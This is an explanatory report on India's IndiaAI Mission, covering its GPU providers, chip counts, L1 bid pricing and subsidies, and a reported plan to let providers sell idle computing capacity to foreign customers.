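# The IndiaAI Mission's GPU providers and the plan to sell computing capacity to foreign customers

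## What was reported in October 2026, and what is the IndiaAI Mission?

The IndiaAI Mission is an Indian government programme that aims to make artificial intelligence cheaper and easier to build in India. The Cabinet approved it in March 2024. Its largest component gives start-ups and researchers low-cost access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Private companies bid to supply most of these chips, and the government, rather than buying them itself, pays part of the price when an approved user rents one.

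On 12 October 2026, Aashish Aryan reported in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* that the government was likely to encourage the winning bidders to offer computing capacity at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world. According to the article, there were 14 such companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services. A senior official explained, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The official said the industry had asked to sell globally and the government had agreed so that the companies would stay profitable until Indian demand picked up.

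### How firm the plan is

The story relies on two unnamed officials. It quotes no company and cites no order, tender document or start date. These gaps are no reason to dismiss it, since the second official knew the bidding terms in some detail, but they make its interpretation depend heavily on the exact verbs it uses.

According to the senior official, the government had already accepted the industry's request but was only "likely" to encourage the companies, and neither official explained how it would do so. It might send the bidders a formal letter, help them find customers, or merely assure them that nobody in the ministry will object. The headline instead describes the companies as likely to offer capacity, though no company in the story had said that it would.

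It is also unclear what the acceptance changed. The companies asked for permission they already had if their contracts let them sell idle capacity to anyone. If the contracts reserved the chips for the Mission's users, the government would presumably have to change something in writing, and no such document is known.

An official told Business Standard that foreign customers could not have the L1 price, which is the lowest price bid for a given chip under the Mission, and would have to pay higher commercial rates. The officials proposed that companies sell foreign buyers the capacity that Indian users were not using.

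News coverage up to early December 2026 seems to contain no order putting the plan into effect, no named official confirming it and no denial. The ministry responsible for the Mission still described the GPUs as going to Indian start-ups and academia in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, an undated notice on a government site last updated on 5 November. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, talked in November about using AI in farming, health and education, and about a roadmap for a home-grown GPU. The summary at the top of Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* does not mention selling capacity abroad.

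The officials' plan has not been confirmed, but an outside study supports their diagnosis. On 27 October the research firm Rhodium Group published *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a study of India's data-centre boom by Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon. They described Indian computing capacity as "severely underutilized at home, despite subsidized rates", and predicted that the country's data centres would mainly serve global cloud companies. The study covers the whole sector, most of which is unconnected to the Mission, so it is better evidence about Indian demand than about the government's plans for its 14 bidders.

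Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that on 11 July 2026 Vaishnaw, the minister, promised more computing capacity to support India's growing AI sector. Three months later, an official said the existing chips lacked users. The two positions are a little awkward together, but they can be reconciled because a government may well buy ahead of demand, and the October story mentions a new bidding round for another 10,000 GPUs. Still, a company with idle chips has an obvious interest in finding customers before the next 10,000 arrive.

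### GPUs, compute and the GPU-hour

A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions very quickly. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit AI because AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. The Mission's best-known GPU is Nvidia's H100. Indian officials use "GPU" loosely and include other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, in their counts.

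"Compute" is the industry's term for computing capacity. Customers need it for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or sound through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. For a large model, this takes hundreds or thousands of linked GPUs running for weeks. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or translate a sentence. A single answer takes very little compute, but demand for inference continues as long as the model has users.

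Mohanty (2024) reported in *Compute for India*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, that OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and that India's National Supercomputing Mission, an older state programme, had a total capacity of 24.83 petaflops. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion calculations a second. On paper, all of the mission's machines together would have needed about 147 days to train GPT-3, but the real figure would differ because scientific computing and AI use different kinds of arithmetic.

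Most AI companies rent at least some of their chips from a cloud provider, which keeps the machines in its data centre and lets customers use them over the internet. Providers charge by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. A start-up that rents eight GPUs day and night for 30 days uses 5,760 GPU-hours. *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a backgrounder from the Indian government's press office, PIB, gives the Mission's subsidised rate as ₹65 an hour. At that rate, the start-up would pay ₹374,400.

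Indians would write that sum as ₹3.74 lakh. Official figures for money, and sometimes for GPU-hours, are in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). When the Cabinet approved the Mission, Analytics India Magazine's *Indian Govt Endorses IndiaAI Mission with ₹10371 Crore Funding* put its budget at about $1.25 billion, implying a rate of roughly ₹83 to the dollar. At that 2024 rate, a lakh of rupees is about $1,200, a crore is about $120,000, and the start-up's month of computing costs about $4,500.

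Renting GPUs by the hour affects the October plan in two ways. First, a provider cannot store an unsold GPU-hour and sell it later, and the chip loses value in the meantime. Mohanty recorded a worry that rapid innovation would make today's most advanced chips obsolete within a few years. Second, distance matters much less than it would for a physical product. A customer in another country can log in to a GPU in Mumbai, so a provider can, at least technically, start exporting from the data centre it already has.

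### The Mission's origin and budget

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. IndiaAI, a unit of the Digital India Corporation, runs the Mission and answers to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY).

The programme has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology listed the allocation for each in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the upper house of Parliament. The dollar figures below use a rate of ₹83 to the dollar.

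| Pillar | What it is for | ₹ crore | US$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to GPUs | 4,563.36 | 550 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-made AI models | 1,971.37 | 238 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 234 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Courses, fellowships and teaching labs | 882.94 | 106 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI for problems that public bodies put forward | 689.05 | 83 | 6.6% |
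| Datasets Platform | Data for training models | 199.55 | 24 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Research and tools for responsible use | 20.46 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 12 | 1.0% |

Compute takes by far the largest share, and several of the other pillars depend on it, most clearly the Innovation Centre. Under that pillar, the government picks Indian teams to build what it calls indigenous foundation models (general-purpose AI systems that others can adapt), and those teams need many GPUs. It had chosen 20 proposals by August 2026. The first results included models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI.

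The original target was 10,000 or more GPUs. *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the announcement on the prime minister's website, PMINDIA, ties that number to the needs of India's own start-ups and researchers. It gives "tech sovereignty" as one of the aims and does not mention foreign customers.

By the end of 2025 the government was reporting 38,000 GPUs, nearly four times the target. PIB's backgrounder described them as "deployed" in one place and "onboarded" in another, but the two words mean different things. A company onboards a GPU when it offers the chip to the Mission, so an onboarded GPU may not be running in a data centre yet, and even if it is, nobody may be using it.

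### Private chips and public subsidy

For most of the Mission's capacity, the government chose what the Cabinet called a public-private partnership rather than buying the GPUs and running a national computing centre itself. Mohanty thought no other way of building at that scale was viable, given the limits on public money. The government is also buying a smaller amount of capacity directly. In August 2026 it told the lower house of Parliament that it had ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops) for a state data centre in Delhi.

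On 16 August 2024 the government invited companies to apply for empanelment, a place on a list of approved suppliers of AI computing over the internet. When bidding closed on 28 November, 19 had applied. In outline, a successful bidder obtains the chips, houses them and keeps them running. An Indian start-up, university or other eligible user applies to the Mission for time on them. If the Mission approves the project, the user pays a reduced price and the Mission pays the company the rest. In February 2026 PIB was still giving the reduced price as ₹65 an hour.

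*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) summarises the ministry's August reply. By then the list had grown to 15 companies, one more than Business Standard counted two months later. The Mission had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours for them, which about 1,060 GPUs could supply by running continuously for a year. This doesn't give a utilisation rate, because sanctioned hours don't measure actual use and some of the 38,000 onboarded GPUs may not have been available, but it does make the officials' complaint about uptake easier to believe.

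This design appeals to the government because private firms put up the capital and public spending is proportional to use. It is risky for the firms because a provider without users gets no subsidy but still has to pay for its chips. The request to sell abroad looks like a fairly direct result of that risk.

People in the field saw the difficulty before the Mission had any GPUs. In May 2024 Mohanty summarised a closed-door meeting of officials, technology executives, start-up founders and academics in New Delhi, and similar meetings in Bengaluru. Many technologists thought 10,000 GPUs were far too few. Mohanty noted that Meta alone expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by 2025. Others doubted that Indian customers would want the capacity. Anecdotal evidence suggested that most Indian start-ups used compute for inference, which needs much less than training, and that the large American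 cloud companies were already meeting that demand. Nobody had reliable data on how much of India's existing capacity was in use.

Both complaints can be true, because a country can be short of the large linked clusters that a few ambitious model-builders want and still have too few ordinary customers to fill 38,000 chips. One remedy Mohanty relayed was for the government to become a large customer itself, especially for its own online services and for non-commercial projects. The October report described a similar plan. The second official told Business Standard that in the latest bidding round the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it to applicants as they came forward. The government, and no longer the company, would then pay for unused hours.

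## Who are the 14 companies, and how many GPUs do they have?

The 14 companies in the October report qualified in the Mission's first two bidding rounds, ten in January 2025 and four more that May. By around mid-2026 they had onboarded about 45,000 chips, more than a third of them from Yotta Data Services. It is unclear how many of those chips are running, because the latest count of installed GPUs, 17,300, dates from June 2025.

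### Ten companies in January 2025 and four in May

Of the 19 companies that bid in round one, 13 met the basic requirements and made presentations to a technical committee, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a press release of 30 January 2025. The committee passed ten:

- CMS Computers
- CtrlS Datacenters
- E2E Networks
- Jio Platforms
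- Locuz Enterprise Solutions
- NxtGen Datacenter and Cloud Technologies
- Orient Technologies
- Tata Communications
- Vensysco Technologies
- Yotta Data Services

The ministry announced the lowest price bid for each type of chip, and the other companies that had passed could supply that type only if they matched the price. The ten had offered 18,693 GPUs between them. *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs* (Agrawal, 2025) reported in February that about 14,000 remained after the matching. Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads* later gave the exact figure, 14,517.

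Companies that resell capacity from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had offered more than half of the lost chips. CIO Insider reported that these companies declined to match the lowest price on 2,400 Nvidia H100s. The loss of the other nearly 1,800 chips remains unexplained.

Agrawal's government source said over 10,000 of the Mission's first 14,000 GPUs were already available from Yotta, E2E, Tata Communications and the AWS resellers. Jio, CtrlS and others still had to buy the rest.

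In March 2025, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, that the government planned to invite new bidders every quarter, who would have to match or undercut the existing prices. The rounds came less often than that. The government announced the results of the second round on 30 May 2025, in the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Seven companies took part, but Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta were already providers. The four new ones were Cyfuture India, Ishan Infotech, Netmagic IT Services and Sify Digital Services.

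Ten companies from the first round and four from the second make 14. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that Vaishnaw told the lower house in July 2025 that 14 providers had onboarded 34,381 GPUs. Business Standard also counted 14 in October 2026 by adding the two rounds.

### Rounds three and four

The third round, later in 2025, added chips but no new companies. ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants, put the addition at about 3,850 chips. They included 1,050 of Google's Trillium TPUs, the first Google chips in the Mission. Some companies only changed their prices. Vensysco, for example, lowered its prices but added no GPUs, according to StartupTalky's *IndiaAI to Procure 3,800+ GPUs in Third Tender to Boost AI Infrastructure*.

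An undated trade report, *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*, lists the nine companies that passed round four's technical test. Six were existing providers: Cyfuture, E2E, Netmagic, Sify, Tata Communications and Yotta. The other three, Paradigmit Technology Services, RackBank Datacenters and UrsaCompute, were new. Yotta alone proposed to supply 17,000 Nvidia B300 chips, which it said would serve global clients as well as the Mission. So at least one provider was already planning to sell abroad, probably months before the officials spoke to Business Standard.

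The government had issued a letter of intent for round four by 28 April 2026, according to TelecomLive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026). In such a letter, the government tells bidders that it intends to sign them up. There seems to be no public list showing which of the nine companies joined.

### Why Parliament heard of 15 providers

The government told Parliament twice in mid-2026 that there were 15 providers, first in the July statement covered in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) and again in the August reply. News coverage of the two statements does not name the fifteenth provider.

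Most likely, one of the three newcomers completed the process after round four. If all three had, the total would be 17. The ministry may instead have begun counting one of the partners in a joint bid separately. Either way, Business Standard's count of 14 covers only the first two rounds, so it is probably one company short.

The official told Business Standard that the government would onboard 10,000 GPUs in the "latest" round, but it is unclear which round that was. It could be round four, the last for which there is a public record. The article also gives an average price "after the first three rounds", which would make the next round the fourth.

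The 10,000 chips seem to fit a later round slightly better, though. The official spoke of them in the future tense more than five months after the letter of intent for round four, and Yotta alone had offered 17,000 chips in that round. The promised five-year purchase also looks like a response to bidders' complaints during round four that contracts were too short. This evidence is not conclusive, because the ministry may have accepted only some of the chips offered or changed the terms partway through.

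### What each company offers

An undated table on IndiaAI's compute portal breaks down each company's chips by type, for a total of 45,081. The table probably dates from the second quarter of 2026. The government was still reporting 38,231 in late March, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), and the headline of Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026), published on 29 June, includes "45K GPUs". The table includes neither the three newcomers nor any B300s, so it seems to leave out at least part of round four.

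| Company | Type of business | Joined | GPUs | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta | GPU cloud | Jan 2025 | 17,408 | 8,192 H100; 8,192 B200; 1,024 L40S |
| Ishan | Google Cloud reseller | May 2025 | 5,552 | 4,548 Trillium; 400 H200; 304 H100; 300 L4 |
| Locuz | AWS reseller | Jan 2025 | 4,400 | 2,100 H200; 2,000 H100; 300 AWS chips |
| Sify | Data centres; Google Cloud reseller | May 2025 | 3,504 | 1,200 H200; 1,000 Trillium; 1,000 L4; 304 H100 |
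| E2E | GPU cloud | Jan 2025 | 3,401 | 2,304 H200; 716 H100; 381 others |
| Vensysco | AWS reseller | Jan 2025 | 2,400 | 2,000 H100; 300 AWS chips; 100 A100 |
| Cyfuture | Data centres and cloud | May 2025 | 1,232 | 400 A100; 304 AMD; 240 Intel; 168 H100; 120 L40S |
| NxtGen | Data centres and cloud | Jan 2025 | 1,080 | 512 H200; 512 AMD; 56 others |
| Tata Communications | Conglomerate | Jan 2025 | 1,060 | 448 H200; 256 H100; 256 L40S; 100 L4 |
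| Netmagic | Data centres | May 2025 | 1,040 | 496 H100; 208 L40S; 200 H200; 136 others |
| CtrlS | Data centres | Jan 2025 | 1,004 | 620 H100; 256 L40S; 128 AMD |
| CMS | AWS reseller | Jan 2025 | 1,000 | 700 H100; 300 AWS chips |
| Jio Platforms | Conglomerate | Jan 2025 | 1,000 | 752 H200; 248 AMD |
| Orient | AWS reseller | Jan 2025 | 1,000 | 700 H100; 300 AWS chips |

The best-known companies are among the smallest providers. Jio Platforms, the telecoms and digital arm of Reliance, and Tata Communications, part of the Tata Group, together offer less than 5% of the GPUs. Eight of the 14 companies offer between 1,000 and 1,232 GPUs, and three of those offer exactly 1,000, which suggests the tender set a minimum.

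Yotta and E2E specialise in renting out GPUs. Yotta, backed by the Hiranandani property group, had committed 9,216 chips by April 2025, according to Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress*. All of its growth since then has come from the 8,192 B200s in the table. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) describes Yotta's orders for 95,000 Nvidia chips, more than twice the number all 14 companies have onboarded. E2E had 1,353 chips in April 2025 and has since added about 2,000 H200s.

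CtrlS, NxtGen, Netmagic and Cyfuture run data centres and sell cloud services from them. Netmagic is part of the Japanese telecoms group NTT and bid in a consortium with another NTT company and the Indian start-up Neysa Networks. Cyfuture was not eligible for round one. According to StartupTalky's *Race Heats Up*, its chief executive said during round two that the company had ordered 1,184 chips, close to the 1,232 in the official table.

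The remaining six companies offer at least some of their capacity through an American cloud. CMS, Locuz, Orient and Vensysco work with AWS, while the official table lists Google Cloud as the provider for Ishan and Sify. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*, a report on the second-round bids, instead paired Ishan with Oracle and Netmagic with Google. The official table is more believable because it lists thousands of Google's own chips under Ishan. Ishan probably added those chips after it first joined, since Digital Terminal's *Ishan Technologies Empanelled as AI Infrastructure Provider Under Government's IndiaAI Mission* mentions only "over 1,000" GPUs, and Ishan's listed Nvidia chips total 1,004.

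The October plan matters more to the companies that own their chips and have to find customers for them than to the six resellers. The owners account for about 27,000 chips, almost two-thirds of which are Yotta's. The resellers account for 17,856, about 40% of the total. AWS and Google already sell computing all over the world, so permission to export would change little for any of the resellers' chips that are in AWS or Google data centres. Some may be elsewhere, since Sify, for one, has its own data centres.

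### The chips

About 82% of the 45,081 chips are Nvidia's, and more than half of the total are H100s or H200s. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is considerably more powerful. The A100 is older than all three. The L4 and L40S are cheaper chips, better suited to inference and graphics than to training large models.

Google's 5,548 Trillium TPUs make up another 12%. The table also includes 1,224 AMD MI300X and MI325X chips, which compete with Nvidia's H100 and H200. Amazon's Trainium chips for training and Inferentia chips for inference account for 1,200, and Intel's Gaudi processors account for 248.

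The total counts every chip equally, regardless of power. In round two, the lowest hourly bid was ₹323 for a B200 and ₹45 for an L4, according to the Press Information Bureau. Sify's 1,000 L4s therefore add as much to the total as 1,000 of Yotta's B200s, although the bids suggest they are worth perhaps a seventh as much.

Some of the GPUs listed may also have been offered but never made available at the Mission's prices. The table lists 700 H100s each for CMS and Orient, but the AWS resellers refused to match the lowest H100 price in round one, and neither company bid in round two. They may have accepted the price later. Jio's entry has grown from the 312 chips CIO Insider reported in early 2025 to 1,000.

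### Why the totals differ

Most of the published totals fit together once each has a date and a definition.

| Date | GPUs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 18,693 | All chips offered by the ten companies in round one |
| Early 2025 | 14,517 | Chips those companies agreed to supply at the lowest prices |
| 30 May 2025 | 18,417 | Chips the government counted before adding round two |
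| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 | The 18,417 plus 15,916 from round two |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | Onboarded chips, as reported to Parliament |
| Later in 2025 | 38,183 | The 34,333 plus 3,850 from round three |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | Onboarded chips, as reported to Parliament |
| About mid-2026 | 45,081 | Chips in the official table of 14 companies |

The rise from 14,517 to 18,417 is the strangest step, because the extra 3,900 chips appeared before the government added round two. Some companies may have come back with lower prices, as CIO Insider said on 30 April that they intended to do. Or the government may have gone back to counting something closer to the original offers. In October 2026, Business Standard still used the figure of 18,693 for round one, although the companies had not agreed to supply that many at the lowest prices.

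The 48-chip difference between 38,183 and 38,231 is easier to trace. Adding round three's 3,850 chips to the May 2025 total gives the first figure, and adding them to the July 2025 total gives the second, so both were probably in circulation because people had started from different months.

Two companies could account for most of the increase from 38,231 to 45,081 chips. The Mission had 1,050 Trillium TPUs after round three and has 5,548 in the table, while E2E added about 2,000 H200s sometime after June 2025. If both increases came after March 2026, they make up all but about 300 of the 6,850 new chips. In November 2026, Digital India's site still gave the total as more than 38,000.

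Larger figures mostly describe plans. The Statesman's *India to add 20,000 GPUs soon, expand AI compute capacity* reports that Vaishnaw promised in February 2026 to add 20,000 GPUs to the existing 38,000 over the following weeks. An undated trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, gives a total of 62,000 and describes the addition as complete. The official table does not support that total, which may include chips that companies had offered in round four but not yet supplied.

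### Onboarded and installed GPUs

The last known count of installed GPUs comes from a 16 June 2025 meeting where IndiaAI's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, reviewed progress with the providers. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, relying on the Economic Times, put the number at over 17,300, about half of the 34,333 GPUs the government had then announced.

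Jio and CtrlS had not yet deployed any of their GPUs, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. E2E said it had made all of its committed GPUs available, a total Inc42 put at about 1,256. Jio and CtrlS were not late. According to Communications Today, the round-one companies had until August, six months from their letter of intent of 7 February. The four companies that joined in May had had only a few weeks.

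To get users from the Mission, a provider had to install its chips and connect its system to the government's compute portal, where users apply for GPU time. By late April 2025, only Yotta, E2E and NxtGen had connected to the portal.

TelecomLive's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* described the 38,000 onboarded GPUs as "up and running" in February 2026, but there seems to be no newer installation count to support the claim. The number installed by late 2026 is probably well above 17,300, because the first companies' deadline passed more than a year ago and the second-round companies have had time to take delivery, but it could still be far below 45,081. Providers can rent out only the chips they have installed, so the size of any surplus for foreign customers depends on the installed count, which the government has not published since June 2025.

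## How are prices set, and who pays what?

The lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price that every provider receives from the Mission. For an H100 rented by the hour, that price has been ₹153 since May 2025. The Mission pays up to 40% of it for most approved users, which leaves them about ₹92 to pay. The Mission pays more for teams building foundation models, apparently the full price, and the government may end up with a small stake in at least one of them.

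### From the lowest bid to a common price

Companies bid separately for each type of chip and each bundle size, from a single GPU to a machine with several. They also quote prices for four rental lengths: on demand (by the hour, with no commitment), one month, six months and twelve months. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) gives the first-round results for 30 combinations of chip and bundle, each with its own lowest bid, called the L1 price.

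E2E Networks won the category for a single H100 SXM, the version of the H100 built for large linked clusters. It bid an hourly rate of ₹170 on demand, ₹149 for a one-month rental, ₹139 for six months and ₹130 for a year. Other suppliers of the chip had to match these prices. The companies bid to supply storage and data transfer in the same way. E2E offered to move users' data out of its system for free, compared with a listed market price of ₹14.82 a gigabyte.

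The lowest bidder also gets the first customers. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, told CIO Insider that Yotta could offer its 8,192 H100s once E2E had run out of the 700 it had committed. A small company can therefore set the price for a much larger one. Cyfuture lowered the H100 price to ₹153 in the second round but has only 168 of the 16,496 H100s in IndiaAI's table of providers.

New bids must match or undercut the existing L1 price, so prices can fall in later rounds but are not supposed to rise. ICAI reported that after small reductions in the third round, the government asked the earlier providers to match them.

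The table shows prices for seven chips across the published results, in rupees per GPU-hour for one chip on demand. The last column assumes the full 40% subsidy.

| Chip | First L1 price | Latest L1 price found | Change | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 323.00 (May 2025) | 290.70 (April 2026) | −10% | 174.42 |
| MI300X | 210.28 (January 2025) | 168.22 (May 2025) | −20% | 100.93 |
| H100 SXM | 170.00 (January 2025) | 153.00 (May 2025) | −10% | 91.80 |
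| H200 SXM | 140.00 (January 2025) | 140.00 (May 2025) | none | 84.00 |
| L40S | 75.00 (January 2025) | 67.50 (May 2025) | −10% | 40.50 |
| Gaudi 2 | 64.00 (January 2025) | 57.60 (May 2025) | −10% | 34.56 |
| L4 | 50.00 (January 2025) | 45.07 (May 2025) | −10% | 27.04 |

The May 2025 figures come from the Press Information Bureau, and the B200's April 2026 price comes from TelecomLive. Some of the older prices still seem to apply, since an official used ₹168 for the MI300X and ₹57 for the Gaudi 2 as examples when explaining the new bidding terms to Business Standard in October 2026.

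Many of the reductions are round percentages. Cyfuture's on-demand bids for the H100 SXM, L40S and Gaudi 2 were exactly 10% below the January prices, and its bid for the MI300X was exactly 20% below. The April 2026 price for the B200 is also exactly 10% lower than the old one. Bids calculated from the cost of chips, power and finance would be unlikely to produce such round reductions every time, so bidders seem to have taken the previous L1 price and cut it by a fixed percentage.

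Because each category has its own auction, better chips sometimes cost less than worse ones. In January 2025 an H200 cost ₹140 an hour on demand, while an older A100 cost ₹151. NxtGen, the winning H200 bidder, complained in its reply to the ministry's letter of intent that the government shouldn't pay exorbitant prices for low-performing GPUs such as the A100 and L4.

Netmagic's second-round bids show how much the matching rule can affect prices. It offered a single H200 at ₹140 and a bundle of eight at ₹1,125, the same prices NxtGen had set in January. For bundles of two and four, which had no earlier price to match, its winning bids worked out at about ₹340 per chip, more than twice as much. Any technical difficulty in supplying a bundle of two could hardly explain a gap that large, so Netmagic probably accepted lower prices for one and eight chips than it would have chosen.

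### What an approved user pays

The Mission's compute is open to researchers, students, start-ups, small businesses and government bodies, among others, according to IndiaAI's portal. Applicants submit documents and a description of their project. The Mission automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours a month, and a committee reviews larger ones, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026).

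A start-up that wants eight H100s for a 30-day month needs 5,760 GPU-hours, just over the limit for automatic approval. At the one-month L1 price of ₹134.10 per GPU-hour, the provider receives ₹772,416. With the full subsidy, the Mission pays ₹308,966 of this and the start-up pays ₹463,450, about a quarter more than the ₹374,400 it would pay at the advertised rate of ₹65.

The ₹65 figure is the average subsidised rate that Vaishnaw gave the lower house in July 2025. In the same answer, reported in Lokmat Times's *IndiaAI Mission*, he put the price of an H100 at ₹92, which is ₹153 less 40% (₹91.80), rounded.

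The ₹65 average is harder to reproduce. In March 2025 the government told the upper house that the average L1 price was ₹115 and that the government would "additionally" support users with 40% of the cost, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). Taking 40% off ₹115 leaves ₹69. The average L1 price would have to be about ₹108 to give ₹65, which is plausible after the cuts in May.

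Neither answer explains what the ministry averaged. The simple average of the 15 single-chip prices in the January tables is about ₹144 on demand and ₹103 for a year's rental, so the ₹115 probably includes some of the discounts for long rentals. Business Standard's October report gives ₹115 as the average after three rounds, but the government had already announced that figure before the second round. The newspaper's price of about ₹140 for an H100 may be old too. It matches the January 2025 on-demand price of the H100 NVL, a version that plugs into an ordinary server, and is close to the six-month price of the SXM version.

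An average across every chip in the Mission's pool would be well above ₹65. Weighting the latest on-demand prices by the number of chips in IndiaAI's table gives about ₹168 before the subsidy and ₹101 after it. This calculation treats every H100 as an SXM and leaves out Google's 5,548 Trillium chips, which have no price in the published tables. Even if Trillium time were free, the average after the subsidy would be about ₹89.

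So ₹65 is a poor guide to the cost of training a large model. On demand, a subsidised user pays about 40% more than that for an H100 and more than two and a half times as much for a B200. Only the cheaper chips, which suit inference, are well below ₹65. Users who can commit for a long time can pay less. In January 2025, the rate for a year's rental of an H200, which is certainly good enough for training, was ₹100, or ₹60 after the full subsidy. An H100 SXM on the same terms came to ₹78.

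The government's Press Information Bureau advertised subsidised rates of under ₹100 an hour in *India AI Stack* (2026), published in February. That holds for the H100 and H200, but a B200 would have cost a user ₹194 an hour at the time. The ₹65 rate is still commonly quoted, though. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) gave it in August as the price the Mission charges start-ups and researchers.

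### Is the L1 price subsidised?

In October an official told Business Standard that foreign customers would not get the L1 price "since that is subsidised by the government". This is confusing, because the government has told Parliament that the L1 price is the price before the subsidy. When an approved user rents an H100 for an hour, the provider gets ₹153 whether the user pays all of it or only ₹92. There is no sign that the Mission pays providers anything more.

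The official may have confused the L1 price with the lower price that users see. Or the official may have meant that the subsidy indirectly makes low bids possible. A provider may accept ₹153 because the Mission brings it customers who could not otherwise afford an H100, and it would want more from a foreign company that had no subsidy. The remark might also refer to the promised five-year purchase of GPU time.

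The official's stated reason for barring sales abroad at the L1 price holds only if that price includes a subsidy, and the published rules indicate that it does not. If it did, Indian taxpayers would be helping to pay for foreign customers' computing, and a ban would be easy to justify. Without a subsidy, a provider that sold an hour abroad at ₹153 would give up only its own profit. The government might still object, for example because it did not want foreign companies competing with Indian start-ups for the cheapest chips.

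### Sarvam's deal and the rule for foundation models

The best-documented rental under the Mission is Sarvam AI's. The company received 4,096 H100s from Yotta for six months, at a cost of ₹246.71 crore, of which ₹98.68 crore was subsidy. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI* attributes these numbers to the IndiaAI website.

Running 4,096 chips continuously for half a year comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, so the ₹246.71 crore bill works out at roughly ₹137 per GPU-hour. If the contract counted six months as 180 days, the rate was just over ₹139, almost exactly E2E's L1 price for a six-month rental in January 2025, which Yotta had evidently matched. The deal is good evidence that L1 is the full price paid to the provider, because the ₹246.71 crore includes the subsidy.

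The subsidy is 40% of the bill, in line with the general rule. Sarvam would then have to pay ₹148 crore. However, Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites a Moneycontrol report that the government would pay all the computing costs of companies developing foundation models, while the subsidy for inference and specialised applications would stay at 40%. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* repeats the distinction. Both articles rely on Moneycontrol's unnamed sources.

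A later official figure supports them. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (21 February 2026) puts the government's "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, which is the entire bill apart from a rounding difference.

Some of this support seems to be an investment. Under the original call for proposals, quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*, IndiaAI would first offer grants or compute credits and might later take equity by mutual agreement. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar called the arrangement compute for equity, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open-Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. By June 2026 the government expected to own 1–2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. In return for the computing, Sarvam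 had given the government compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must turn into shares, and the government expected them to convert during a funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion.

The size of the stake roughly indicates how much of the support the debentures cover. At that valuation and about ₹94 to the dollar, ₹98.68 crore would buy only 0.7% of Sarvam, the remaining ₹148 crore just over 1%, and the full bill about 1.75%. The last two figures fall within the reported range. The first could too, because such debt often converts at a discount, and a 30% discount would raise it to 1%. The evidence is therefore inconclusive, but it fits an arrangement in which the government pays the whole bill, treats 40% as the ordinary subsidy and receives shares for some or all of the rest.

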